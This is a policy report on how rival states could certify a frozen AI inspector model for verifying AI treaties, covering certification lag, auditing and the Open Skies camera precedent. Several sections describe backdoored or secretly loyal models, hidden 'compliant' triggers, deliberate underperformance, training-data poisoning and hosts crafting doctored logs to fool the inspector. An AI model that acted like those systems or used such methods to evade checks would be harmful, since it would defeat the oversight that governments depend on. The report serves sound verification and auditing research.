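# Certification lag and obsolescence of agreed AI inspector models

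## What an agreed AI inspector is and why its approval can go out of date

An inspector model is an AI model that the parties to an agreement accept to examine AI systems or records and to report only the kind of result they have agreed on. Suppose that two states agree to cap the computing power that either may spend on training a single AI system. The evidence of compliance is in the logs of each state's data centres, which record what the chips ran and for how long, and in the weights of its models, the billions of numbers that training produces. Neither state will hand these over, because a rival could use them to copy the models or learn how the engineers built them. The two governments instead pick a separate model, test it until both accept it, and let it read the logs and weights inside the inspected state's facility. The only information that leaves the facility is the model's result,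 "compliant" or "not compliant".

No government has publicly accepted such an inspector, so any figure for how long acceptance would take, or how long it would last, is an estimate. Time matters because rivals can only accept one exact version of a model, which must then stay unchanged while developers keep improving the systems it has to examine.

### A model in place of a trusted go-between

Parties who distrust each other have two established ways to compute a joint answer from secret data. They can give the data to a go-between they both trust, or they can use cryptography. With secure multi-party computation, for instance, two people can find out which of them is richer without either learning what the other owns. But somebody must first write the question as a circuit of elementary operations. This is easy for comparing two numbers, but nobody knows how to do it for a question like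 whether a set of logs conceals a forbidden training run.

For loose questions of that kind, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind proposed replacing the go-between with a capable machine learning model, in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025). They call this a trusted capable model environment. The parties agree beforehand on the model, its prompt, and its permitted inputs and outputs. In one example, which resembles an arms inspection, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores personal data insecurely, and the company wants to keep its code secret. Both approve a model and a prompt, and the model then reads the code and the database and can answer only "YES" or "NO".

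Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must be stateless, meaning it keeps no trace of what it has read, so nobody can later extract one party's secrets from it. Information may flow only along paths the parties have fixed in advance and can check. The model must also be trustworthy and able to do the task to a standard all parties accept. To show what full compliance might look like, they imagine a model built into its own hardware. The parties radiograph the device and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), restrict its answers to a number from 1 to 10, and cut the power to wipe its memory.

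Statelessness and controlled information flow are properties of the equipment and last as long as nobody tampers with it, but capability depends on what the model has to examine. Shumailov and colleagues assume an initial vetting to establish that the model performs acceptably at deployment, and continuous monitoring to catch attacks on the system. They do not discuss how long the initial finding about performance holds, and the immutability they ask for rules out further training, the usual remedy.

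The guarantees are also weaker than those of cryptography. A cryptographic protocol comes with a proof that rests on a hard mathematical problem, whereas confidence in a model rests on tests. In a small test, Shumailov and colleagues generated a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 nodes and asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether a given three-colouring was valid, meaning that no two connected nodes shared a colour. The model was right 35% of the time. When it called a colouring valid, it was correct in 83% of cases, but it recognised only 14% of the valid ones. An inspector with the same error rates would wrongly accuse about six out of seven honest hosts, and about one in six of its findings of compliance would be false. Models of late 2026 are far stronger, so these figures have little bearing on a present-day inspector, but they illustrate that error rates are specific to one model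 and one task, and that the parties would have to measure them. The same model succeeded more often when it wrote a program to check the colouring, which suggests giving the countable parts of an inspection to ordinary software.

### The 2026 prototype and the "evaluations bot"

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, note that the earlier proposal gave no concrete details for building such a system, and they built one. Their version runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose memory other software on the machine cannot read or alter. The parties use remote attestation to check what is running there. The processor hashes the loaded code, producing a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes. It combines the hash with a fresh random number from the party requesting the check and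 signs the result with a key locked in the hardware. The random number prevents an operator from replaying an old answer that was accurate when it was signed.

Sealing the model in was not enough, because its replies can still reveal secrets. Duddu and He therefore trained their model to resist requests for sensitive text and added a monitor that screens each reply and rewords any that reveal too much. These protections lowered performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points. Their three applications are civilian: answering questions about a private document, finding what several private lists have in common, and retrieving answers from a private database. In one respect, leakage would be easier to limit in an arms inspector, because a verdict with two possible values can carry at most one bit of information per inspection.

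Rival states would find the prototype's assumptions hard to accept. Duddu and He assume that every party trusts the chip manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia. Both companies are American, so the Chinese government would have to rely on a signing key that an American firm had put in the chip. Duddu and He also leave out side channels, which leak information indirectly through the timing of a computation or the power it draws. A state that controls the building could easily measure these. The prototype shows that engineers can put the parts together, but it doesn't show whether two hostile governments would trust the result.

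*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had proposed a similar device for verifying treaties. Scher and Thiergart examine how governments such as those of the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an agreement while well-funded state agencies try to cheat. Besides reading logs, an evaluator may have to run repeated experiments on a model and retrain it with direct access to its weights to find out what it can do, and few governments would let foreign officials do this. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides jointly build an "evaluations bot" to carry out the procedure and release only a harmless final result. They estimate that such a bot is one to four years away, provided that developers can make such systems competent, trustworthy and robust to adversaries.

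Scher and Thiergart also warn that a model capable enough for a given task may not be trustworthy. This complicates replacing an outdated inspector with the newest and strongest model, which outsiders have also had the least time to study. For agreements needed soon, they put more weight on whistleblower protections and staff interviews, which require no new technology.

### Host and monitor

In arms control, the host is the party whose systems or sites are inspected, and the monitor is the party that relies on the inspection to judge whether the host complies. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a 2019 paper by Brotz from the US Sandia National Laboratories, describes how each comes to trust a measuring instrument. The host must be satisfied that the equipment is safe to use in its facilities and reveals no secrets beyond what the treaty requires. The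 monitor must be satisfied that the equipment gives correct and complete data and that nobody has altered it to fake compliance.

Brotz calls the host's process "certification" and the monitor's "authentication", as specialists generally do. For an inspector model, "certification" is more useful as a name for the whole process by which all parties accept one exact version, with "host certification" for the host's part. "Authentication" keeps its usual meaning.

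The two demands differ because each side fears a different fault. The host worries that the inspector model will reveal too much, for example by encoding a stolen detail in the time it takes to answer. The monitor worries about false reports, which could come from a hidden trigger that makes the model return "compliant" whenever a certain phrase appears in the logs. Measures that reassure one side can alarm the other. If the host keeps sole control of the machine, its secrets are safer, but the monitor has more reason to suspect tampering. In a reciprocal treaty, each state is host at home and monitor abroad, so each has both worries about the same model.

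Brotz reduces the two to a common test: the equipment must have the functions that the parties agreed on and no others. Inspectors can apply it by exact comparison, checking the software against a trusted master copy, in full or by its hash, and rejecting it if even one bit differs. They can also apply it by functional comparison, working out what a design does and checking that against the agreed list of requirements. Brotz thinks exact comparison can give great certainty but expects functional comparison to leave some doubt, even for circuit boards and ordinary programs. The contrast is sharper for a neural network, because anyone can hash a file of weights but nobody can read off from the weights a full list of what the model will do. The parties therefore have to put their effort into establishing that one version is acceptable, after which they can quickly confirm by hash that it hasn't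 changed. If it does change, the hash can't show that the new version is acceptable, and the parties have to repeat the slow work of establishing that.

### Freeze date, certification lag and capability gap

Certification needs a freeze date, after which the candidate inspector's weights and software may not change. The certification lag is the time from the freeze date to the inspector's first day in service. During the lag, both sides test the model, argue over the results and prepare the sites, while the model learns nothing new.

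In the meantime, the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, keeps moving. It includes unreleased systems because they are among those a treaty would most need to cover. The capability gap is the distance between the inspector and the frontier, counted in doublings of a chosen measure, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. The doubling time is how long the frontier takes to double on that measure. In a hypothetical example, a model that was at the frontier when the parties froze it in January 2027 and entered service in July 2028 would have a lag of eighteen months. If the doubling time were six months, the gap would be three doublings, a factor of eight, when the model entered service, and five doublings, a factor of 32, a year later.

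An inspector may also lag behind the best closed models on the date it is frozen. Shumailov and colleagues note that, in practice, full attestation in secure hardware restricts the parties to open models, whose weights anyone can obtain. The best open models may be less capable than the best closed ones.

How much a capability gap matters depends on the job. Adding up the chip-hours in a log and comparing the total with a limit takes no more skill in 2030 than in 2027, if the log is accurate and its format stays the same. An inspector's age matters far more when it has to judge what a stronger model can do. Scher and Thiergart list among the known weaknesses of evaluations that testers may miss abilities that a later technique would bring out, and that developers, or the models themselves, may deliberately underperform. An inspector frozen before such a technique appeared would probably miss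 those abilities, and a much more capable model should be able to mislead it more easily. The tolerable gap is the largest capability gap at which the inspector still does its assigned task well enough. An inspector's service life runs from its entry into service until the gap exceeds that limit, and the recertification interval is the time between its entry into service and its successor's.

A fixed model has another weakness, which would grow even if frontier AI stopped improving. Both sides need to study the weights before accepting them, and Shumailov and colleagues point out that access to an open model lets an attacker construct deceptive inputs offline. A host could try millions of doctored logs on its own copy and submit the one that passed. The longer the model stays in service, the more time the host has to search for such a log, and the better its AI tools for doing so become.

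### US-China talks as of December 2026

The United States and China do not yet have an agreement that an AI inspector could help verify. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, within the regular trade consultations. Later that month President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of results, in which the AI item consists of the channel and an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with no provision for verification. The White House also announced the continued dialogue and the channel, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,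 found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

The United States and China came closest to common ground for an inspector on November 10, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. States that compare testing methods might eventually agree on a shared test, but describing a method to a rival is a much smaller step than letting a jointly approved model read one's own weights. A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain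 Unclear* (2026). No public account of a separate November round of the dialogue seems to have appeared by early December.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. A brief news summary, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), says they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" but does not specify any. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)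 points out that neither government has explained how that would work. Checking for human involvement would require inspecting military command systems, which states guard at least as closely as model weights.

Brotz's procedure begins with a list of requirements that all parties have accepted, but the United States and China have not yet agreed on a limit to base one on. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

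## What rivals must do before they accept an inspector model

Certification begins with a written statement of what the inspector must establish and ends when a sealed machine at a host's site starts its first inspection. In between, the parties choose a model, freeze it, test its accuracy and whether it leaks secrets, search it for planted behaviour, and secure the hardware. They can rehearse the tests on earlier versions and fix the faults they find, but only results from the frozen version count. Most of the negotiation therefore happens before the freeze date, and only work after that date adds to the certification lag.

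### Agreeing on the claim and the permitted answer

Nobody can inspect for an aim as vague as "safe AI development". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24 by the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, examines how the US and Chinese governments could turn such aims into concrete claims they can check. The paper discusses three complementary approaches to checking a claim, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and notes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. An inspector model would probably combine oversight with infrastructure, since it reads records as a human official would but depends on machines that both sides trust.

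*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), gives two examples of a checkable claim: that a developer trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, and that the model scores below a certain mark on a risk test. It warns that governments would still need a separate analysis of whether such a rule reduces the danger they care about. It also treats the computing a state declares separately from the computing it hides. An inspector model can examine only what the host shows it, so it could support the claim that "the logs from this site for these six months contain no training run above the limit", but not the claim that the host has no secret data centre. However good the model was, the parties would need intelligence work or whistleblowers to check the second claim.

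Rivals must also agree on which answers the inspector may give. If it could answer only "compliant" or "not compliant", it would have to guess whenever the logs were incomplete, so a third answer, "cannot decide", seems sensible. Adding it raises the most information one answer can carry from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits. The number of questions matters more, because a monitor who could choose thirty yes-or-no questions could identify one item among a billion (2^30 is slightly more than a billion). The agreement therefore has to specify the wording of the prompt and the number of runs as well as the allowed answers.

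Limiting the inspector model to a one-bit answer protects the host much better than it protects the monitor. One bit is too little information to leak a design, but the monitor can still receive a false "compliant". The tests that follow are therefore harder for the monitor.

### Choosing where the model comes from

The candidate can be one side's own model, an open-weight model or a model that the two sides train together.

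The most capable candidate for inspector may be a model that one side built itself. The builder knows how the model was made, but the other side has to consider that the builder may have taught it to lie for them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call the most sophisticated form of this a secret loyalty, in which a model works for somebody's interests across many situations without needing a trigger phrase. They judge that models at the time of writing lacked the awareness and agency for this but may acquire both in the near future. The builder also has reason to hesitate, because a rival that receives the weights for testing gets a strong model without paying to develop it.

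Using an open-weight model reveals no secrets, and outside researchers may already have studied it for a year or more. But a company in a particular country still trained it, and others may have interfered. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher working alone corrupted the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, so that users could get past its safeguards; a state agency could presumably do more.

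Joint training would let both sides see the data and the code from the start. This fits how Brotz would like treaty partners to check equipment, which is by following a device through its development. They would compare the circuit diagram with the agreed requirements, then the board layout with the circuit diagram, and so on, using each output they accept as the reference for the next. One partner could instead present a finished device, but Brotz expects that the inspections would then be harder and the results less certain. Downloading a set of weights is equivalent to receiving a finished device.

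The training data would still be hard to check. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to corrupt models of up to 13 billion parameters, and anyone who read only a sample of the data would probably miss so few. For a joint project, verification would be a smaller obstacle than the cost and the exchange of engineering knowledge that each side would rather keep to itself. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates agreements to pool resources for a shared goal as already verifiable.

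A likely compromise is for both sides to take an open-weight model and train it further for the inspection task under joint supervision. They would know the full history of this last stage of training but would have to take the earlier stages largely on trust.

### Freezing the weights: exact and functional comparison

On the freeze date, both sides record a hash of the weights, the prompt and the surrounding software. After that, checking whether a copy matches exactly takes little effort. The prototype built by Duddu and He took about a minute to hash a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters. If hashing time grows in proportion to model size, a model a hundred times larger would take less than two hours on the same equipment.

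Exact comparison also settles doubts about weights that have been in the host's custody. Under Brotz's rule, the party that last had sole control of a piece of equipment counts as its provider, even if it bought the equipment from a shop. A host that has kept the weights in its own building for a month would count as their provider, but the monitor can recompute the hash to check whether the host has changed them, which is simpler than any test for chips.

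Functional comparison, which means checking whether the model does what the parties agreed and nothing more, is much harder. Nobody can read a model's functions from its weights, so the parties have to infer them from its behaviour on test inputs, and they can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A log of one thousand words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could take about 10 to the power of 4,700 forms. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss a rare phrase that changed the model's verdict.

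Taken literally, "nothing more" would rule out every general-purpose model, since all of them can also write poems and computer code. The parties can only ask for the weaker condition that none of these extra abilities changes a verdict or leaks a secret.

Any change to the weights reopens the whole question of how the model behaves. When engineers revise an ordinary program, they can compare the two versions line by line and often limit new tests to the parts affected. Further training shifts many weights slightly, and nobody can tell from the shifts which behaviour they will alter. Duddu and He encountered this problem when they trained models not to reveal sensitive text. On one of their tasks, the training raised the share of indirect questions that drew a secret out of Google's gemma-2-9b from 61% to 89%. A separate program that screened the answers then reduced it to 5%. *Auditing Games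 for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment led by the UK AI Security Institute in which training on one correct worked example was enough to restore the full performance of models that had been deliberately underperforming. That change was welcome, but an equally small amount of training might do harm. The parties could agree in advance to accept certain updates after a shorter set of tests, though this would reduce trust somewhat.

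### Testing accuracy and leakage

Accuracy tests need cases to which both sides know the right answer. No host will supply real records of its own violations, so engineers have to write realistic logs, some honest and some containing a hidden violation. The number of cases needed depends on the error rate the parties can tolerate. Suppose they will accept a false accusation in at most one out of a hundred honest inspections. If the inspector makes no mistakes on *n* honest cases, the parties can be 95% confident that it meets this limit once 0.99 to the power of *n* falls below 0.05, which takes 299 cases. A limit of one in a thousand takes 2,995. If the inspector makes one mistake, the parties need more than 470 cases for the one-in-a-hundred limit.

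The same arithmetic is less reassuring for missed violations, because it holds only if the test cases resemble the real ones. A cheating host will look for the one kind of violation that the inspector overlooks, so each side should also write the hardest cases it can think of. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices. This suits this stage well because everybody can study how the testing works, but nobody can train the candidate on the questions beforehand. Brotz suggests having one organisation build the verification equipment and another test it blind, and sees this as a possible model for international cooperation.

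The host will care more about leakage. Duddu and He tested three small open-weight models on three tasks each, using ordinary questions, questions designed to extract protected details, and indirect requests to describe or spell out those details. The extraction questions succeeded in 49% to 100% of attempts without protection, depending on the model and task, and in 0% to 4% with it. A government guarding the weights of its best model probably would not accept a 4% extraction rate, though a company might.

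An inspector that can only return a verdict cannot leak information through its wording, but it could still do so less directly. An observer can estimate the length of a model's answer from the time it takes, so Duddu and He made every answer run to the same length and discarded the padding. Similarly, every inspection would need to take the same time, whatever the logs contain and whatever the verdict. The host's engineers would also have to measure the machine's power use and radio emissions.

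### Searching for planted behaviour

The monitor's main worry is a model that passes every accuracy test and then gives false answers when it matters. To learn how often auditors would catch this, researchers plant flaws in models and have auditors look for them. Brotz proposes testing equipment checks in much the same way, by trying the method on altered designs to see how many alterations it catches and on unaltered ones to see how many it wrongly rejects.

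In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed aim, which was to exploit the scoring used in its training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. People cannot repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents examine the same model. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent working alone found the aim in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and the rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic had also used this model while developing the agents, so the figures may somewhat overstate the agents' ability.

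Sheshadri and colleagues widened the test to 56 models. Each had one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and the researchers had trained them all not to confess when asked. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, a second model that generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on conversation alone by more than about two percentage points.

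These rates give a rough measure of how much a clean audit should reassure a rival. Suppose a government thinks a candidate is equally likely to be honest or corrupted, and its auditors find the fault in 58% of corrupted models and never suspect an honest one. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability of corruption is 0.5 × 0.42 divided by (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5), or about 30%. At the detection rate for the hardest group, it is 44%. The agent in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and the much stronger models of late 2026 would probably do better. But a state trying to corrupt an inspector would also have stronger models to help it.

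The assumption that auditors never suspect an honest model is also too generous. Every model in the AuditBench tests had something to find, but Taylor and colleagues included honest models in theirs. They gave a team of three or four auditors five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the underperforming models and accused all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average. An experiment with one team and five models cannot establish an error rate, but it suggests that an honest candidate could fail its audit, and that the two governments would then argue about whether the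 finding was real.

Better access can help, but results differ on which kind. Anthropic's agents relied heavily on tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data. In the AuditBench tests, however, tools that read internal activity did worse than varied questioning. The case for access to training data is stronger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) questioned models secretly loyal to one politician. They detected nothing unless they already knew who the politician was, and then in at most 17% of attempts with any one technique. Checking the training data, however, picked out the planted examples.

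This evidence favours training the inspector jointly, or at least jointly supervising the final training. With an open-weight model whose developer has not released the training data, the auditors could do little beyond questioning the model and studying its weights.

### Securing the hardware and entering service

Approving a model's weights gives rivals little assurance if the machine running them can alter the model's answers. Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to develop, among other things, small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, tamper-resistant enclosures, and ways to check a chip's scanned layout against its published design. They expect that a determined state could get round hardware-based verification until there is substantial progress on these problems. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre, perhaps on neutral ground,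 where both sides have inspected the equipment and can run confidential computations.

Chips are the most awkward component. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the two sides probably couldn't find chips they both trust, because each would fear that the other's spies had compromised the design. The essay is more optimistic about physical inspection and about each side trusting its own chips. Rivals might get round the problem by running the same frozen model on two machines, one with each side's chips, and accepting a verdict only if the machines agree. Both machines would need to calculate in exactly the same way, since small numerical differences between chips can change a model's output. Baker and colleagues outline options for controlling these differences.

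The host and the monitor then inspect the complete machine with the frozen model loaded. Engineers install the machine, recompute the model's hash and run a trial inspection on invented records. The inspector enters service when both governments have signed.

It is not obvious who would sign off on an inspector model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes a gap between expertise and authority in both the United States and China. Within the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most expertise in testing frontier models, but it has no power to license or block them. The security agencies have more authority but less experience with such tests. China has not clearly assigned any body to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Since the tests will leave some doubt, each side needs officials who understand how serious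 that doubt is and have the authority to accept it.

### Published estimates of the time needed

No published estimate covers exactly the certification lag. The closest is Scher and Thiergart's estimate of one to four years for an "evaluations bot", their term for a whole class of systems that would do confidential work with AI. It includes both design and implementation, so much of that time would come before any freeze date. They assume political will like that in the United States after September 11, 2001, and expect that fewer than 200 experts could solve the remaining technical problems in a year. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates. Duddu and He's prototype appeared in September 2026, less than two years after Scher and Thiergart published in November 2024. That interval is near the lower end of the range, but no government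 has vetted the prototype.

Harack and colleagues estimate the time needed for a broader system, in which states could verify rules about the computing done in data centres. They consider this impossible today but possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made", and their summary of different agreements assumes five years of serious effort. That effort would cover special-purpose hardware in the data centres as well as the mutually verified facility. An inspector model would need that facility or something similar, but not necessarily the hardware. Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, whereas Scher and Thiergart make optimistic ones, which may account for part of the difference between the estimates.

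Asia Society expects the US-China talks on AI safety to be "at least a one to two year process". The likely result is a set of technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures, well short of an arms-control treaty, so an agreed inspector would presumably take longer. Such talks can also lapse. The two governments held a round in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society says this was mainly because the channel was staffed by generalist diplomats and security officials, without the institutions that had technical knowledge of frontier models or authority over them.

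Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give federal agencies up to 30 days with an unreleased model for classified evaluation. That period covers only the testing, by a government working with a cooperative company from its own country. Testing a rival's model, or one that a rival has helped to train, would take longer.

### Three estimates of the certification lag

The certification lag, L, has to be estimated from these figures and judgement. The estimates below are in months and are not based on any actual case.

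| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the freeze date** | | | |
| Agree on the claim, the permitted answer and the tests | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| Choose the model and prepare it | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Total before the freeze | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| **After the freeze date** | | | |
| Test accuracy and leakage, side by side | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Search for planted behaviour | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Settle disputed findings | 1 | 3 | 6 |
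| Inspect the hardware with the model loaded | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Install, run a trial inspection and sign | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **Certification lag (L)** | **6** | **18** | **36** |
| From first talks to service | 18 | 42 | 84 |

The low estimate assumes that both governments treat this as an emergency. It also assumes that they choose an open-weight model that researchers know well, finish the hardware before the freeze and test in parallel. The month for testing accuracy and leakage matches the 30 days in the executive order. Two months to test for planted behaviour is long compared with the 240 person-hours in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues. A team of four could work that many hours in a week and a half, but the auditors in that experiment failed. Twelve months of preparation is the very bottom of the Asia Society range, which is for a more ambitious result.

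In the middle case, the parties jointly train an open-weight model further. Each side repeats the other's tests, one suspicious finding takes a few months to resolve, and the inspectors send some of the hardware back for changes. An L of 18 months seems a reasonable planning figure for two governments that want the scheme to work but don't trust each other.

In the high case, the two sides test one after the other, both feel obliged to apply a new auditing method that appears halfway through, and an election may replace the officials in charge. There is no upper limit on how long this can take, since either government can keep asking for one more test.

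Work on the hardware before the freeze adds no months because it runs alongside the talks. The 12, 24 and 48 months allowed for preparation match the one to four years that Scher and Thiergart give for sufficiently secure execution environments. If the hardware is late, the parties can keep L from growing by delaying the freeze, since an unfrozen model can still improve. Of the total times of one and a half, three and a half and seven years, the first two lie within Scher and Thiergart's range, and the third exceeds even the five years that Harack and colleagues assume for a broader system.

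A failed candidate complicates the calculation. Suppose in the middle case the auditors find a real fault seven months after the freeze. Repairing it changes the weights, so the parties set a new freeze date and restart the tests. L for the repaired model is still 18 months, because it is counted from the new date, but the inspector enters service at least seven months later than planned. If engineers have only patched the old model, its abilities also date from at least seven months before the new freeze. Using a newer model would avoid that, but the auditors would then have to start from the beginning on a system they know less well.

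## How long the Open Skies Treaty took to approve digital cameras

The closest precedent for certifying an inspector model is the Treaty on Open Skies, under which states photograph each other's military sites from the air. Its members had to accept each new type of camera before anyone could use it. In 2006 they began work on replacing film cameras with digital ones, and the first digital camera flew on a treaty mission in July 2014.

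Governments signed the treaty in March 1992, and it came into force in January 2002. By 2010 it had 34 members, including the United States, Russia and most of NATO. Each member may fly unarmed aircraft over the others a limited number of times a year and must accept flights in return. The observed state is like the host of an AI inspection, and the observing state is like the monitor.

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) allows only sensors that all members can buy commercially. It limits cameras to a ground resolution of 30 centimetres, so objects closer together than that must blur into one. Spitzer (2019) explains in *Cooperative transparency* that this is enough to detect a tank but not to recognise its antenna. Spitzer, a physicist at the University of Hamburg, attended the treaty's talks on sensors as an observer.

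### How the members approve a camera

A camera's resolution depends on its height. A lens that resolves 30 centimetres from 3,000 metres resolves about 15 from 1,500. The members can therefore allow a powerful camera by setting a minimum height for its use, which is the lowest height at which it stays within the resolution limit. To find this height, experts from several countries examine images taken as the aircraft flies over a row of black and white bars of different widths, and look for the narrowest bar they can make out. On later missions, inspectors from the host state ride along and check the altitude.

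Before that test, the state that wants to use the camera has to carry out long flight trials. It sends the other members the results, with documentation of the sensors and software, and then demonstrates its procedures at a "pre-certification" event. Brookings, a US think tank, noted in 2016 that the other states' experts may also examine the aircraft and the image-processing equipment, and that any member can have a working group meet to answer its questions. The certification event takes place only after these steps. SC Media's *Russia seeks to use 'high-powered digital cameras' on planes flying over U.S.* reports that a State Department spokesperson gave the whole period as 120 days.

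The original rules, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty*, allow seven days for a certification event, with at most three eight-hour periods for examining each aircraft on the ground. The states taking part then write a joint report. The aircraft may not fly treaty missions until they agree on the report, and states that did not take part have no right to reject it. Woolf (2019), in *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty*, writes that new sensors also need consensus in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, where all the members meet, so one objection can block a sensor.

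Most of this procedure corresponds to host certification, because states that will be photographed want to be sure that the camera does not capture too much. Authentication is simpler than it would be for an inspector model, because people from both sides watch the images being processed and each side gets a copy. An official who doubts an analyst's reading of a photograph can look at the photograph, whereas a monitor that receives only the word "compliant" has no underlying data to examine.

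### Four years to write the rules

Software can enhance a digital image, whereas nobody can add detail to a film negative after developing it. *Entering the digital era of the Open Skies Treaty* (Orych, 2015) describes how experts from the member states tried to make sure that no known technique would improve the digital images beyond a resolution of 30 centimetres. Polish experts, for example, checked whether a picture was sharper where the software had stitched two images together. They analysed more than 2,000 results from almost 110 observers and found no difference.

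The experts eventually banned all optical line scanners, which build up a picture row by row. Some of these scanners have two rows of detectors offset by half a pixel, which almost doubles the resolution, and the experts found no physical way to confirm that this feature was off. Testers of AI models face a similar difficulty because they may miss abilities that a later technique would bring out.

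The talks were also slow to start. The sensor working group resumed in 2005 after more than seven years of inactivity, according to the *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010) from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which provides the treaty's meeting rooms and administrative support. In 2008 the group spent a week with seven camera manufacturers, and an American member arranged test flights and shared the data with the whole group. The commission changed the rules on cameras in May 2010 and adopted rules on image processing about a week before the review conference opened on 7 June.

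In the 2011 article *Open Skies in Turbulence*, Spitzer counts four years of discussions and tests and says the reservations came mainly from Russia. A German company had presented a large digital mapping camera in 2000, ten years before the rules allowed one.

The working group announced in June 2010 that all the digital decisions were complete, but Orych writes that the treaty permitted only film until the middle of 2013, and the members had to revise the rules again after the first certification. A US compliance report, reprinted on the blog Vessel of Interest (2016), lists five new decisions in March and April 2015. They followed a year of American work on procedures acceptable to both US agencies and the other members. Two governments that write the first rules for certifying an inspector model should expect to revise them right after their first use.

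### The dispute over Cyprus

From January 2011 to July 2012, a dispute over Cyprus's application to join the treaty largely paralysed the commission. Cyprus had applied in 2002. Turkey, which does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus, vetoed the application, but it stayed on the commission's agenda for more than eight years. Turkey then began blocking any agenda that mentioned the application, while Greece insisted on keeping it there.

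The members could not hold a regular decision-making session until 24 October 2011, when they set the flight quotas for 2012 and extended the existing certification rules. Spitzer expected the quarrel to return and delay the decisions needed for a new Russian aircraft, the Tu-214.

It is hard to tell how much delay this caused. In 2011 Russia had ordered German digital cameras and planned to install them the following year, but in 2013 it presented a different camera, the OSDCAM4060, which a small Moscow company had built from forty small cameras. Russian engineers would probably have needed much of that time even if the commission had met every month.

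### Eight months for one signature

Fifty-eight experts from 22 states examined the OSDCAM4060 between 21 and 27 September 2013. Orych calls this first digital certification "slightly problematic" but successful in the end. The US government took another eight months to sign. Spitzer attributes the delay to American agencies suspicious of how much information the camera could gather.

In April 2014 the Russian foreign ministry complained that the United States was the only member making demands that were not in the treaty (TASS, *US stance on Open Skies Treaty non-constructive*, 2014). The same month, a US House committee approved a bill to block money for certifying better Russian sensors. Senior officials would first have had to certify that Russia was no longer occupying Ukrainian territory, that it was complying with two other arms treaties, and that the sensors posed no high risk to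 US security (The Washington Times, 2014). Only the last of these conditions concerned the equipment.

The US gave the last of the 34 approvals on 2 June 2014, despite opposition from the Pentagon, according to TASS's *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights*. The camera flew its first mission in July, over Poland.

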